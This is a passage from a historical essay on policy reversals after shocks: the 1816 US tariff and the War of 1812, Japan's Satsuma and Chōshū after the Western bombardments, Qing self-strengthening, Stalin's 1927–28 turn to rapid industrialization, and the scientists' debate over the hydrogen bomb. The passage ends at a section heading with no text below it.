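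The War of 1812 ended much better for the United States than the fighting had gone. Britain had defeated France and no longer needed to interfere with neutral ships, so it offered mild peace terms, not the ruinous ones Federalists had predicted. Americans remembered the successful defense of Baltimore and New Orleans, and they remembered that New England states, where the Federalists were strongest, had threatened to leave the Union when the war was going badly. The Federalists now looked unpatriotic and alarmist, and their party soon disappeared from national politics.

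The War of 1812 was probably not the only cause of the Federalists' collapse. They had lost the presidency in 1800, and Nivola notes that voters still associated them with the sedition laws of 1798 and that their outlook fitted poorly with an increasingly egalitarian country. But the war hastened their end, which made the tariff easier to pass. By 1816 the Federalists were the party of importers and shipowners, and Irwin points out that without them Congress had no organized party in favor of low tariffs. The war therefore helped manufacturers by changing some Republicans' minds and by ruining the party most likely to resist. This is close to the prediction of Sabatier's framework that a shock takes resources from one coalition and gives them to another.

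### How much of the change the war explains

Manufacturers had begun moving towards the Republicans about twenty years before the War of 1812. Hamilton needed revenue from imports to pay the public debt, so he kept duties low enough for imports to keep coming. Manufacturers wanted British goods kept out, and they drifted away from the Federalists (Irwin 2003). New York's General Society of Mechanics and Tradesmen changed sides in 1794, and the Jay Treaty with Britain, which ruled out discriminating against British goods for a decade, alienated other manufacturers. Jefferson and Madison did not favor factories, but they wanted to punish Britain by restricting its trade, which would help manufacturers nearly as much as a protective tariff.

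By 1810 Madison's Treasury secretary, Albert Gallatin, was proposing that the government lend manufacturers between $5 million and $20 million. The historian Lawrence Peskin, whom Irwin cites, found that the Republican press was already much friendlier to manufacturing than the Federalists were by the time of the embargo.

The manufacturers' change of party closely resembles Karol's account of a party taking in a new group, and it weakens the claim that the War of 1812 caused the reversal. But Congress ignored Gallatin's proposed loans in 1810 and passed a protective tariff in 1816, so the war probably turned growing sympathy for manufacturing into votes. The manufacturers' change of party also can't easily explain the southern votes, since few manufacturers lived in the South. The war explains more of the reversal there, where the party had the least to gain from industry.

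A different objection is that the war changed interests more than beliefs. New firms started while imports were shut out, and when trade resumed in 1815, a surge of British goods threatened to ruin them. Import prices fell by 28 percent between 1814 and 1816, and the firms' owners petitioned Congress for help. Irwin stresses that Congress never set out to create these industries and only responded to pressure from them once they existed. If so, even a Congress that had learned nothing about national defense might have raised the tariff in 1816, at least with northern votes.

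In *Trade Disruptions and America's Early Industrialization*, Davis and Irwin (2024) estimated how much industry the trade disruptions of 1807–14 created. They used an annual index of industrial production, built from physical quantities such as the amount of cotton that American mills used. They compared output during and after the disruptions with the earlier trend, and separated "infant" industries that competed with imports, such as cotton textiles, from industries that depended on foreign trade, such as shipbuilding.

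Between 1811 and 1814 the output of infant industries nearly tripled, while that of trade-dependent industries fell by almost 70 percent. The two changes roughly cancelled out, and total growth did not speed up. After 1817, the output of infant industries was about 13 percent above its earlier trend, that of trade-dependent industries 26 percent below, and total industrial output about 9 percent below. The exact figures deserve some caution because the index uses stand-ins, such as newspaper circulation for paper production, and new technology and the 1816 tariff may also have affected the later numbers. But the difference between the two groups is large enough to show even in rough data.

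A Republican who believed in 1816 that the war had made the country industrialize faster was probably wrong. The change in the mix of industries mattered more for politics because it determined who lobbied Congress. New England is the clearest example. Its shipowners had opposed trade barriers, but its politicians came to support protection as mills replaced shipping. By 1820 Connecticut and Rhode Island were fairly firm supporters, while Massachusetts, which had far more shipping to lose, hesitated, according to Teaching American History's *The Tariff History of the United States Part I*. Daniel Webster of Massachusetts spoke against the tariff of 1824 and voted for the much higher one of 1828. Like Calhoun in 1816, Webster ended up backing protection, but no enemy threatened the country in those years, and he changed his position because his constituents had changed how they made a living.

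### The South turns back

Irwin gives three reasons for southern support of the 1816 tariff: the government needed revenue, another war with Britain seemed likely, and British imports were flooding in. By 1820, none of these reasons held. A financial panic had struck, the price of cotton was collapsing, and northern manufacturers were asking for more protection. The tariff votes he describes show how quickly southern support fell.

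| Tariff bill | House | Senate | The South |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1816 | 88–54 | Passed | Split, leaning slightly against |
| 1820 | 91–78 | Failed by one vote | Senators voted 14–0 to shelve it |
| 1824 | 107–102 | 25–21 | Almost entirely against |
| 1828 | 105–94 | 26–21 | Almost entirely against |
| 1832 (a reduction) | 132–65 | 32–16 | Split in the House, mostly against in the Senate |

Some of the southern opposition to tariffs came from growing northern demands rather than a change of mind. Southern members had said in 1816 that they would oppose any further protection. In 1820 Lowndes defended the law he had drafted and agreed that the government should help manufacturers, but argued that it already helped them enough. The average duty on dutiable imports rose from about 25 percent in 1820 to 62 percent in 1830, the highest in American history.

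Votes from this period can also mislead. In 1828 southern members opposed the tariff bill but voted to keep its very high duties on raw materials, hoping to make it so bad for New England's manufacturers that New England would help defeat it. But the Senate raised the duty on woolen goods, enough New England senators then supported the bill, and it passed. Anyone who looked only at the votes on amendments might conclude that the South had become protectionist.

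Unlike Lowndes, Calhoun abandoned the principle, which makes his a clear case of reversal by conversion. In 1816 he had voted for a protective tariff on grounds of national security. As vice president in 1827, he cast the deciding vote against a bill to protect woolens. In 1828 he secretly wrote the "Exposition" for South Carolina's legislature. It declared protective duties unconstitutional because the Constitution allowed import duties only for revenue.

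His support for the 1816 tariff is harder to classify. It broke with his region's interests and his party's old doctrine, but he had entered Congress only in 1811, as a War Hawk, and Irwin describes no earlier opposition to protection. The war probably led him, as a young nationalist, to take a position unusual for a southerner, and peace led him back to the usual one.

Cotton explains part of Calhoun's second change of position. It made up almost half of American exports by 1821, and South Carolina's planters were struggling to compete with growers on newer, more fertile land further west. Slavery explains a good deal more. Calhoun wrote in 1830 that the tariff was "the occasion, rather than the real cause" of the conflict, which he traced to slavery and to the South's position as a minority in the Union. Randolph had already warned that a Congress with the power to build roads wherever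 it liked could also free every slave. Many southerners came to think that a federal government strong enough to protect industry was a danger, and once the fear of Britain had faded, no other concern outweighed this one.

Some politicians still accepted the defense argument. Andrew Jackson, a general in the war, voted for the 1824 tariff as a senator from Tennessee and said the country should never forget the experience of the war. Madison, in retirement, thought Congress had pushed protection too far, but he still defended it as constitutional and told southerners that they greatly exaggerated the harm. Jefferson was more skeptical of the 1824 law. Of the leading Republicans who had changed their views because of the British threat, Madison held most firmly to his new position.

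In November 1832 a South Carolina convention declared the protective tariffs void within the state and threatened to leave the Union if the federal government tried to collect them by force. Jackson, now president, replied that "disunion by armed force is treason". Most other southern states disliked the tariff but would not support nullification. Congress ended the crisis with the Compromise Tariff of 1833, which promised to reduce all duties above 20 percent to that rate over nine years, as Irwin explains in *Antebellum Tariff Politics*. Lowndes's bill had scheduled the same rate for cotton cloth in 1816. Irwin attributes the low tariffs that followed the compromise largely to the western states. They had voted with the North for protection in the 1820s, but better transportation was turning them into grain exporters, which gave them the same reason as the South to keep trade open.

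## Comparing reversals on industrialization in Japan and the Soviet Union

Samurai who had tried to drive foreigners out of Japan were building railways with British engineers within a decade, and Joseph Stalin took over a program of rapid industrialization soon after expelling its main advocates from the Communist Party. Both cases resemble the Jeffersonian Republicans' enactment of much of Hamilton's program after a war. But neither Japan in the 1860s nor the Soviet Union in the 1920s had free legislative votes that would show who changed sides and when, so historians have to work out the causes from the order of events, private letters and reports, and countries where a similar shock had a different result. They usually compare Japan with Qing China, which lost two wars to European powers between 1839 and 1860.

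### The movement to expel foreigners

The Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers, had kept almost all Europeans and Americans out for more than two centuries. An American squadron forced an opening in 1853–54, and in 1858 the shogunate signed treaties that opened ports, limited Japan's control over its tariffs and let foreigners answer only to their own consuls' courts. Opponents took up the slogan *sonnō jōi*, "revere the emperor, expel the barbarians", and called for power to be restored to the emperor, who reigned in Kyoto with little of it. According to *Great Britain, the Great Powers, and the Shimonoseki Incident* (2021), young samurai turned against the shogunate because the foreign intrusion humiliated them and their rulers seemed unable to deal with it.

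About 260 lords governed their own domains under the shogun. The movement had a strong following in Satsuma and Chōshū, two powerful domains in the southwest, but its influence on their governments differed. Brinkley's *Japan*, an old history, describes hostility to foreigners throughout Chōshū. In Satsuma, most samurai shared this hostility at first, including the future leaders Saigō Takamori and Ōkubo Toshimichi, but the lord and his chief vassals did not.

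Both domains opposed foreign trade, foreign residents and the treaties, but not Western machines as such. Many who wanted the foreigners gone also wanted Western guns to drive them away. The later reversal was about dealing with foreigners. It concerned industry only indirectly, because Japan could hardly have industrialized quickly without foreign trade and foreign engineers.

### Kagoshima and Shimonoseki

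In September 1862 Satsuma samurai killed an English merchant who had ridden too close to the procession of their lord's father. Britain demanded compensation, and in August 1863 seven British warships arrived at Kagoshima, Satsuma's capital. The shore batteries opened fire, and the ships shelled the town. The British lost 13 men and Satsuma five. Osborne writes in *British naval units bombard and largely destroy the Japanese city of Kagoshima* that casualties were light but the damage was extensive, and that Satsuma "eventually gave up its anti-Westernism".

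Brinkley goes further and says that the bombardment convinced "all classes in Satsuma" that resistance was hopeless. That claim is hard to verify, but the leaders' conduct did change quickly. By the end of 1863 they had agreed to pay compensation and asked the British to help them buy a warship. In 1865 they smuggled a group of students and officials to Britain, and in 1867 they opened a cotton mill with English machinery.

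Chōshū took longer. The emperor had ordered the expulsion of foreigners to begin in June 1863. The shogunate did not intend to enforce the order, but Chōshū's batteries began firing on American, French and Dutch ships in the Shimonoseki Strait. American and French warships retaliated within weeks. Chōshū rebuilt its batteries and kept the strait closed for another year. In August 1864 its troops attacked Kyoto, hoping to regain influence at court, and lost to a much larger force that included Satsuma troops. Two weeks later British, French, Dutch and American ships destroyed the batteries at Shimonoseki, and landing parties carried off about 60 guns. Chōshū reopened the strait only after this defeat.

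The raids of 1863 didn't change Chōshū's policy, and may have hardened it. The policy did change after the defeat of 1864, but that came just after a defeat by domestic opponents, so the naval attack may not have been the only cause.

### Change before the bombardments

Some of the change had begun earlier. Shimazu Nariakira, lord of Satsuma from 1851 to 1858, built iron furnaces, a glassworks and one of Japan's first steamships. His successors cut the works back, and British shells destroyed much of what remained. This is good evidence that Satsuma's rulers already knew the value of Western industry before the bombardment, which mainly weakened those of their samurai who still wanted to fight.

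Chōshū's students are less convincing evidence of a reversal. In June 1863, within days of the first shots at Shimonoseki, five young samurai left secretly for Britain with the help of domain officials. The officials still wanted to expel foreigners, and they sent the students to learn about Western ships and weapons so that Chōshū could fight more effectively later.

The journey changed the students' minds more than their sponsors intended. Two of them, Itō Hirobumi and Inoue Kaoru, had helped burn down the new British legation in January 1863. When they learned in London that the powers were planning to attack Chōshū, they hurried home to argue against fighting, but the domain's leaders rejected their advice in the summer of 1864. Both men had changed their minds before the final bombardment but gained influence only after it. This resembles Hans Noel's idea that in a crisis a party adopts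 views that a few people had worked out earlier.

Seeing foreign power firsthand did not always have that effect. Takasugi Shinsaku, another Chōshū samurai, visited Shanghai in 1862 and saw how much the Chinese there had to defer to Europeans. After returning home, he led the attack on the legation.

### Civil war and the alliance of 1866

After Chōshū attacked Kyoto, the shogunate raised an army to punish the domain. Conservatives took control of Chōshū in late 1864 and submitted. In January 1865 Takasugi led a revolt with militia units that mixed samurai and commoners, and his side won within a few months. The two sides fought over whether to submit to the shogun, not over policy toward foreigners, but by then the victors had given up on expelling them. Chōshū's position changed because Takasugi, Itō and Inoue changed their minds and then replaced the domain's government.

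Satsuma and Chōshū had been enemies in Kyoto, and Brinkley writes that a real coalition between them had seemed impossible. But in March 1866 they made a secret alliance against the shogunate. Satsuma had already helped Chōshū get around a ban on arms sales by buying Western rifles in its own name, and Chōshū used them to defeat a second shogunal army that summer. In January 1868 the two domains and their allies seized the palace in Kyoto and proclaimed the emperor's restoration.

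Not all of their supporters had changed position with them. According to *Life and Letters of Joseph Hardy Neesima*, a biography of a Japanese Christian educator, the leaders had used hatred of foreigners to destroy the shogunate, while most of their followers wanted expulsion and a return to isolation. The new government promised within weeks to honor the treaties. When samurai killed French sailors at Sakai in March 1868, it ordered the men responsible to kill themselves. Some of the leaders probably kept using the slogan for several years after they stopped believing in expulsion, so it is hard to date their reversal from their public statements.

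### What survived of the slogan

Emperor Meiji's Charter Oath of April 1868 promised to seek knowledge throughout the world. The government set up a Ministry of Public Works in 1870. Of the five students from 1863, Itō and Yamao Yōzō helped to run the ministry, and Inoue Masaru ran the railways. The first line, between Tokyo and Yokohama, opened in 1872 with British engineers and a British loan. The state also built a model silk mill with French machinery and opened mines and arsenals. Ōkubo, who became home minister in 1873, directed public money to private manufacturers, and in the 1880s the state sold many of its factories to private owners.

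Reverence for the emperor became the official basis of the new state. The policy of expelling foreigners ended, but much of its purpose survived in a new slogan, "rich country, strong army". The movement had wanted to stop foreigners from dictating to Japan, and successive governments worked to undo the treaties. Foreigners lost their separate courts in 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. The reversal probably lasted partly because leaders could present industry as a better way to reach the movement's goal.

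### Defeat without a comparable reversal in Qing China

China had earlier and heavier defeats. Britain forced it to open ports in 1842, and British and French troops occupied Beijing in 1860. The first defeat changed little. After the second, officials began a program they called "self-strengthening". Zeng Guofan and Li Hongzhang founded the Jiangnan Arsenal in Shanghai in 1865, and it built China's first steamboat and made its first steel, according to Chiculture, a Hong Kong website on Chinese history. *Military Investment and the Rise of Industrial Clusters* (2025) puts investment in the defense sector at 3.5 percent of national income. It also finds that the program spread technology more widely by hiring technicians, founding translation schools and buying foreign machines, but that China did not industrialize as Japan and Russia did.

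The governor in China's most famous railway story may have objected less to the railway than to foreigners building one on Chinese soil. The British firm Jardine, Matheson built the 15-mile line near Shanghai in 1876 without permission. Macmillan's *The Self-Strengthening Movement*, a textbook chapter, reports that the provincial governor, Shen Baozhen, bought it in order to tear it out. Many Chinese thought railways upset the balance of nature, but Shen had previously run a modern naval shipyard.

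Before 1868, Japan and China responded to defeat in fairly similar ways. Both bought ships, hired foreign instructors and built arsenals, with little coordination between central and local governments. But in Japan, Satsuma and Chōshū used their new weapons against the shogunate, and the winners could then remake the state. In China, Zeng and Li had raised their armies to fight the Taiping rebels, whose war with the dynasty killed millions, and they used the new technology to keep the existing government in power. No Chinese faction that had opposed Western industry went on to both adopt it and take office.

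That fits Taylor's theory of creative insecurity, since China's rulers had more to fear from rebellion at home than Japan's did. But there are other explanations. A note to *Study of Modernization in China & Japan* mentions that Japan was aware of the Western military threat earlier and more immediately, and that its elite were warriors while China's were civilians. Both would have made Japan's leaders quicker to see a naval defeat as proof that their country lacked something it needed.

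China changed course after Japan defeated it in 1894–95. In *Naval Warfare and the Refraction of China's Self Strengthening Reforms*, Benjamin Elman, a historian at Princeton, argues that the loss convinced many Chinese that self-strengthening had failed and that they needed deeper political and cultural change on Japan's model. They quickly forgot how much technology China had already adopted. The usual story that China stood still is therefore partly a product of the defeat, which makes it a risky explanation for why China lost.

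### Stalin, Bukharin and the Left

In the Soviet Union the dispute was about how fast to industrialize. Under the New Economic Policy (NEP), which Lenin introduced in 1921, peasants could sell their grain on the market. The Left Opposition around Leon Trotsky wanted the state to build industry faster and to take more of the money for it from better-off peasants. Nikolai Bukharin, the party's leading theorist, wanted to keep the peasants' goodwill and let industry grow as their demand for its goods grew.

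Stalin, the party's general secretary, sided with Bukharin. He did not oppose industry, and the party congress they dominated in December 1925 made industrialization its goal. But in April 1926 the Central Committee rejected Trotsky's proposals for a faster program, and Stalin mocked them. According to Trotsky, Stalin compared building a large dam on the Dnieper to a peasant buying a gramophone instead of repairing his plough.

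*When the Soviet Union Entered World Politics* (Jacobson, 1994) shows that Stalin preached economic self-sufficiency in public while privately pressing colleagues to seek foreign loans. According to a secret memorandum that Jacobson quotes, Stalin still wrote in December 1927 that the Soviet Union could not rebuild its economy without foreign capital. If the memorandum is genuine, he had not yet settled on the program he later made famous.

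### The war scare of 1927

Soviet leaders had worried about Poland since it defeated the Red Army in 1920, and more so after Józef Piłsudski, who led Poland in that war, seized power in May 1926. Events in the spring of 1927 alarmed them further. In April Chinese police raided the Soviet embassy compound in Beijing, and Chiang Kai-shek's forces massacred Communists in Shanghai. In May British police searched the Soviet trade offices in London, and Britain broke off diplomatic relations. On 7 June a Russian exile murdered the Soviet envoy in Warsaw.

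The press filled with warnings of war, and people hoarded food. Stalin, on vacation, told the Politburo to declare imprisoned monarchists hostages and immediately shoot five or ten of them, according to *The First Stalin Mass Operation (1927)* (Velikanova, 2013). The OGPU, the political police, executed 20 people without trial and arrested others across the country.

The Left tried to use the crisis too. Its leaders blamed Stalin and Bukharin for the disaster in China, where Moscow had told the Communists to ally with Chiang. Trotsky then suggested that in a war the opposition might have to take over the government, as Georges Clemenceau had done in France in 1917. This was a serious mistake, because it let Stalin accuse the Left of deserting the country in the face of an enemy. He did so at a party meeting that summer, where he spoke of "the real and actual threat of a new war". In November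 the party expelled Trotsky and Grigory Zinoviev, and in December it expelled another 75 of Trotsky's followers.

### The grain crisis and the faster program

In August 1927, during the war scare, the Politburo approved new industrial projects. Investment in state-planned industry rose by half over the next two economic years. The party could still have done this within NEP, but in November and December peasants sold the state half as much grain as a year earlier. They feared war and famine, and the state paid them badly and offered them little to buy.

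In January 1928 the Politburo sent officials into the countryside to seize grain, and Stalin spent two weeks in Siberia directing the seizures. He concluded that richer peasants were sabotaging the state and that only large collective farms could feed an industrial country. Bukharin blamed low productivity and bad prices. The leadership eased the seizures in February, but Stalin restored them in May and June, and he and Bukharin soon stopped speaking. Stalin called for a "tribute" from the peasantry to pay for industry. This was harsher than the policy of the Left, which had wanted peasants to join collective farms voluntarily.

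The first Five-Year Plan began in October 1928, and the party adopted the plan's most ambitious version the following spring. Bukharin lost his Politburo seat in November 1929. By March 1930 the government counted more than half of all peasant households as members of collective farms. The famine that followed in 1932–33 killed millions.

Stalin's reversal was a conversion, in that he adopted a policy he had opposed, and he then secured it by removing colleagues who would not follow. Several members of the Left reconciled with him in 1929 because they thought he was carrying out their program. This outcome fits badly with Sabatier's framework, in which a shock strengthens the coalition whose policy then wins. The war scare helped destroy the Left, but its policy won anyway. The Left's defeat probably made the policy easier to adopt, since Stalin no longer had to admit that a rival had been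 right.

The scare's effect on the decision was mostly indirect. The party had made industry its goal in 1925, and the army was already demanding forced industrialization in the mid-1920s, according to Harrison's *The Dictator and Defense*, which suggests that Stalin may have supported it in exchange for the generals' loyalty. The sharpest turn came in 1928, months after the panic, during a grain crisis. But the panic had helped to cause that crisis and had damaged the leaders' trust in the peasants. Police counted 7,269 cases of defeatist talk between June and August 1927, more than two-thirds of them among peasants, some of whom said they would turn their rifles on the Communists if war came. The police had reasons to exaggerate, but letters to newspapers and party reports described the same mood. *The 1927 Soviet War Scare*, a study of the peasants' role, concludes that the scare changed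 how the regime and the peasants saw each other and whether either thought a compromise possible. NEP was that compromise, so this may be the scare's most important effect on industrial policy.

### Did the leaders believe in the threat?

Nobody was planning to attack the Soviet Union in 1927, and Harrison says that Moscow knew this. Velikanova lists several historians, including Alfred Meyer, John Sontag and Nikolai Simonov, who argue that Stalin deliberately exaggerated the alarm to defeat his rivals. She contrasts them with Sheila Fitzpatrick and A. V. Golubev, who see much deeper causes. But Sontag's view is more mixed, according to the historian Shinji Yokote's summary of his article: Soviet leaders were genuinely anxious in 1926, and the events of 1927 increased their sense of urgency, which they also exploited in the party struggle.

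Whitewood (2019), in *In the Shadow of the War*, uses archival evidence to make a good case that the fear was sincere but badly mistaken. The day after the Warsaw murder, Stalin wrote to his ally Vyacheslav Molotov that he felt the "hand of England" in it. He was still warning Molotov about a Polish-led coalition in September 1930, when he had no party rivals left to frighten. Stalin could have lied in these private letters, but he had little to gain from misleading Molotov.

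There is also good evidence that Stalin used the threat of war, raising and lowering his estimate of the danger as it suited him. In March 1927 he told railway workers that there would be no war that year. By the summer, when he needed a weapon against the Left, he was calling the danger "real and actual". In October he mocked the Left as hysterical for predicting war.

Separating belief in an eventual war from belief in an imminent one resolves much of this dispute. Stalin seems to have been sure that the capitalist powers would attack some day, but to have doubted that they would do it soon. His policy of building steelworks fits that view, because steelworks take years to build and would help only if the war came later. A leader who expected an invasion within months would have bought weapons and stored grain. Stalin did ask for grain reserves in July 1928, naming Poland as the possible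 enemy, but he wanted enough for the first six months of a war he did not think was near.

Organizations below him had their own reasons to exaggerate. Poland did run spies and support armed groups in Ukraine, so the threat had some basis. But when Soviet authorities arrested 90 people there around 1925 and accused nine in ten of espionage, Polish intelligence thought fewer than half of the charges were accurate. The OGPU kept reporting plots by a Polish military organization that no longer existed. In July 1927 a senior Soviet official told German generals that he expected Poland and Romania to attack within months, but he was also asking them for help with weapons production.

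Maxim Litvinov, the deputy foreign minister, was among the officials who judged the threat correctly. He told Stalin twice in early 1927 that Poland was not about to attack and that there was no reliable evidence that Britain was pushing it to. Stalin was unconvinced, and after the murder in Warsaw even Litvinov spoke publicly of "militant imperialism".

In the 1927 war scare, Soviet leaders feared the wrong enemies. Germany, which invaded in 1941, was then the Soviet Union's closest partner among the large powers, and its officers were preparing to train on tanks at Kazan. Soviet heavy industry certainly mattered in the war against Germany, which can make the decision to industrialize rapidly look farsighted. But the government had acted on an exaggerated threat, and the later, real one doesn't show that its judgment was sound or that the policy had to kill so many people.

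### What a few countries can show

China's experience refutes the claim that a severe defeat always produces a reversal. But comparing only China and Japan can't show why Japan reversed its position and China did not, because the two countries differed in too many ways at once. Japan had a military elite, semi-independent domains and no rebellion on the scale of the Taiping.

Satsuma and Chōshū make a closer comparison, since they shared a language and a political system and changed position in the same decade. Satsuma's leaders, who had never been deeply committed to expelling foreigners, settled within months of one bombardment. Chōshū's leaders were committed to it, and changed position only after two rounds of attacks and a defeat in Kyoto. This suggests that a party's earlier commitment affects how large a shock it takes to change its position, though two domains are too few to establish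 this.

The countries also learned from one another, so a shock in one country influenced thinking in the next before that country had its own shock. This makes them less useful as separate tests. In the 1840s the Chinese scholar Wei Yuan urged his government to master Western techniques in order to resist the West, and his book attracted more interest in Japan than in China. Fifty years later Chinese reformers were studying Japan.

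Judging China only against Japan is also a problem because Japan is the exceptional case, and treating it as normal makes every other country look like a failure that needs explaining. *Reflections on the Comparative Study of Modernization in China and Japan* quotes the objection that modernization is not "a horserace", and notes the historian Paul Cohen's view that both countries did relatively well by world standards.

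Choosing cases for their dramatic reversals also leaves out shocks that strengthened opposition. In Korea, for example, French troops landed and then withdrew in 1866, and American troops did the same in 1871. The regent took the withdrawals as victories and put up stone tablets around the country declaring that anyone who favored peace with the Western barbarians was selling the nation.

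## The archives of the atomic scientists' movement, 1945–1963

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and several of the scientists who had built the American one responded by opposing the hydrogen bomb. Two years later some of them were helping to build it. The atomic scientists' movement is the closest precedent for a safety movement led by a technology's makers, and people who write about AI often cite it. The evidence is also better than for Japan or the Soviet Union in the 1920s, because many of the scientists' letters, committee minutes and security files are now open. Historians can often date a change of mind to within a few weeks.

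### The Franck Report and the federation

The movement grew out of the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb. The project began because of fear that Germany might build one first, and its scientists worked quickly for the same reason. In June 1945, after Germany had surrendered, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, wrote to the government about what should come next.

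*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the United States could not protect itself by staying ahead in nuclear weapons. Other countries already knew the basic science, and the Soviet Union probably had its own uranium. A larger stock of bombs would not help much either, because an enemy who expected to be outgunned might strike first. The committee guessed that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, which turned out to be about right.

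The Franck Report of June 1945 argued that only an international agreement could keep the United States safe, and that only a lack of trust stood in the way of one. Dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would destroy much of that trust, so the report proposed first demonstrating it to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. If an agreement was impossible, the report argued, an arms race was coming, and the United States should delay revealing the bomb so that its rivals would start later. This argument is unusual because it treats competition with a rival as a reason for restraint.

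The government did not take the advice. J. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, sat on a panel of four physicists who told the secretary of war that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

That autumn, scientists at Chicago, Los Alamos and other project sites formed local associations, which soon joined to form the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). They campaigned against a bill that would have given the military a large say over atomic energy. In 1946 Congress instead passed Senator Brien McMahon's bill, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). This was a success for people with almost no experience of lobbying. Their larger aim, international control of the bomb, had failed by the end of that year.

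### Why international control failed

Oppenheimer helped write the first American plan, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* after Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who led the work. The report proposed an international agency that would run only the dangerous activities, such as mining uranium and making bomb material, and leave the rest to governments and private researchers. A country caught carrying out the dangerous activities itself would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it claimed. The report acknowledged that the plan would hasten the end of the American monopoly, since the agency would need American knowledge.

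The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. He added punishments that no Security Council member could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed banning and destroying the bombs first and arranging the controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

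The American and Soviet governments each wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's terms made the plan harder to accept, but gentler ones would probably have failed too, because Stalin was already building his own bomb and was unlikely to let a foreign agency run Soviet mines and factories.

The failure affected what scientists thought about the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which would use an atomic bomb to set off a far larger explosion in a form of hydrogen. Galison and Bernstein (1989), in *In Any Light*, traced the leading scientists' positions through letters and minutes and found that most of them changed sides more than once. During the war they had supported the bomb almost as a matter of course. In September 1945, soon after Hiroshima, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised the government not to develop it. Compton wrote that they would "prefer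 defeat in war" to a victory that caused so much human suffering. But by early 1947 Fermi was urging work on the bomb and Oppenheimer had uneasily agreed, and by 1948 Compton supported it too.

Galison and Bernstein attribute these changes to the failure of the Baruch plan and the worsening Cold War. Opposition had therefore been weakening for more than two years before the Soviet test. But support for the hydrogen bomb remained lukewarm. The physicist Edward Teller, who had wanted one since 1942, recalled that only three senior physicists worked on it between 1947 and 1949, none for more than eight months.

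### The Soviet test and the October 1949 report

In September 1949, an American plane over the North Pacific picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test. Physicists had predicted that the Soviets would have a bomb about five years after Hiroshima, but Los Alamos had been planning on 1952, and the news alarmed Washington.

Lawrence, Teller and Lawrence's Berkeley colleague Luis Alvarez took the test as proof that the country needed a hydrogen bomb. Lawrence and Alvarez told McMahon, who now chaired Congress's committee on atomic energy, that the Soviets might already be ahead in developing one. McMahon became the bomb's strongest advocate in Congress, which set him against many of the scientists who had backed his bill in 1946.

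The AEC put the question of the hydrogen bomb to its General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired. Eight of the nine members met in Washington at the end of October. The General Advisory Committee (1949) judged that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, but no member would endorse such an effort. They pointed out that the bomb's power had no natural limit, since designers could keep adding fuel, and that nobody could use it against military targets alone. They supported other work on nuclear weapons. In the same report, they asked for more bomb material, atomic bombs suited to the battlefield, and continued work on the "booster", an atomic bomb strengthened with a little hydrogen fuel.

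Six members, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, wrote that nobody should ever produce a hydrogen bomb, which they thought could become "a weapon of genocide". They did not expect American work on it to deter the Soviets. They argued that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its stock of atomic bombs. They also thought that by not developing the bomb, the United States could set an example that might limit how total a war could become.

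Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "an evil thing considered in any light", but made their advice conditional. They wanted the president to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought this could work without inspectors, because a country developing the bomb would have to test it and others would probably detect the test. Their position implied that the United States might need the bomb if the Soviets refused.

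Lee DuBridge, a physicist who had signed the majority statement, defended the point about retaliation with arithmetic. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful destroys about 100 times the area. He estimated that about 30 atomic bombs could do the same job on any realistic target, and that each hydrogen bomb would use the material and reactor time needed for eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he concluded that the hydrogen bomb would be only two or three times cheaper per unit of area destroyed. This was a reasonable case against needing the weapon, but it did not address how frightened Americans and their allies would be if only the Soviets had it.

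Galison and Bernstein point out that neither group explained why it had accepted slow work on the bomb since 1947 and then turned against it just after the Soviet test. The most likely answer is that the test had changed the proposal from a minor research project to a crash program. The groups were responding to the same event as Lawrence, but they saw it as a sign of a dangerous arms race that they might still be able to stop.

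Colleagues also influenced one another. Nine days before signing the majority statement, Oppenheimer wrote to Conant that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". Conant had already said the bomb would go ahead "over my dead body", and several participants in the debate remembered him as the leader of the opposition. Years later Oppenheimer told an interviewer that going along with Conant had been a mistake.

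### Truman's decision

The advisers lost the argument within three months. The five AEC commissioners split three to two against the hydrogen bomb in November. They told the president in a memorandum, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that they had been reviewing their whole program since the Soviet explosion. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed forces, replied that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets to have the weapon if the United States did not.

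Harry Truman asked three officials to advise him on whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal, now the AEC's chairman, was against it and the defense secretary was for it, so Acheson, now secretary of state, had the deciding voice. Oppenheimer tried to persuade Acheson to oppose it and failed. An associate remembered Acheson asking how anyone could get "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On 31 January 1950 the three recommended going ahead, Lilienthal reluctantly, and Truman agreed in a seven-minute meeting.

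Truman had barred officials and scientific advisers from discussing the bomb in public, which hurt its opponents most, since many of them were advisers. In a poll taken around the time of his announcement, 73 percent approved of building it and 18 percent did not. But about half of the respondents wanted to try for an agreement with the Soviets first, and by March 68 percent did, although most expected the attempt to fail. The scientists' preferred policy was therefore more popular than the first figure suggests. Even so, Galison and Bernstein think Truman's views, Congress and his trust in Acheson made the decision virtually inevitable.

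The day after the announcement, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. In March, before anyone knew whether the bomb would work, he secretly ordered preparations to mass-produce it. The FAS kept its position, and on 5 February its council asked for a new commission, like the one Acheson and Lilienthal had led, to rethink atomic policy.

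### Urey and Bethe

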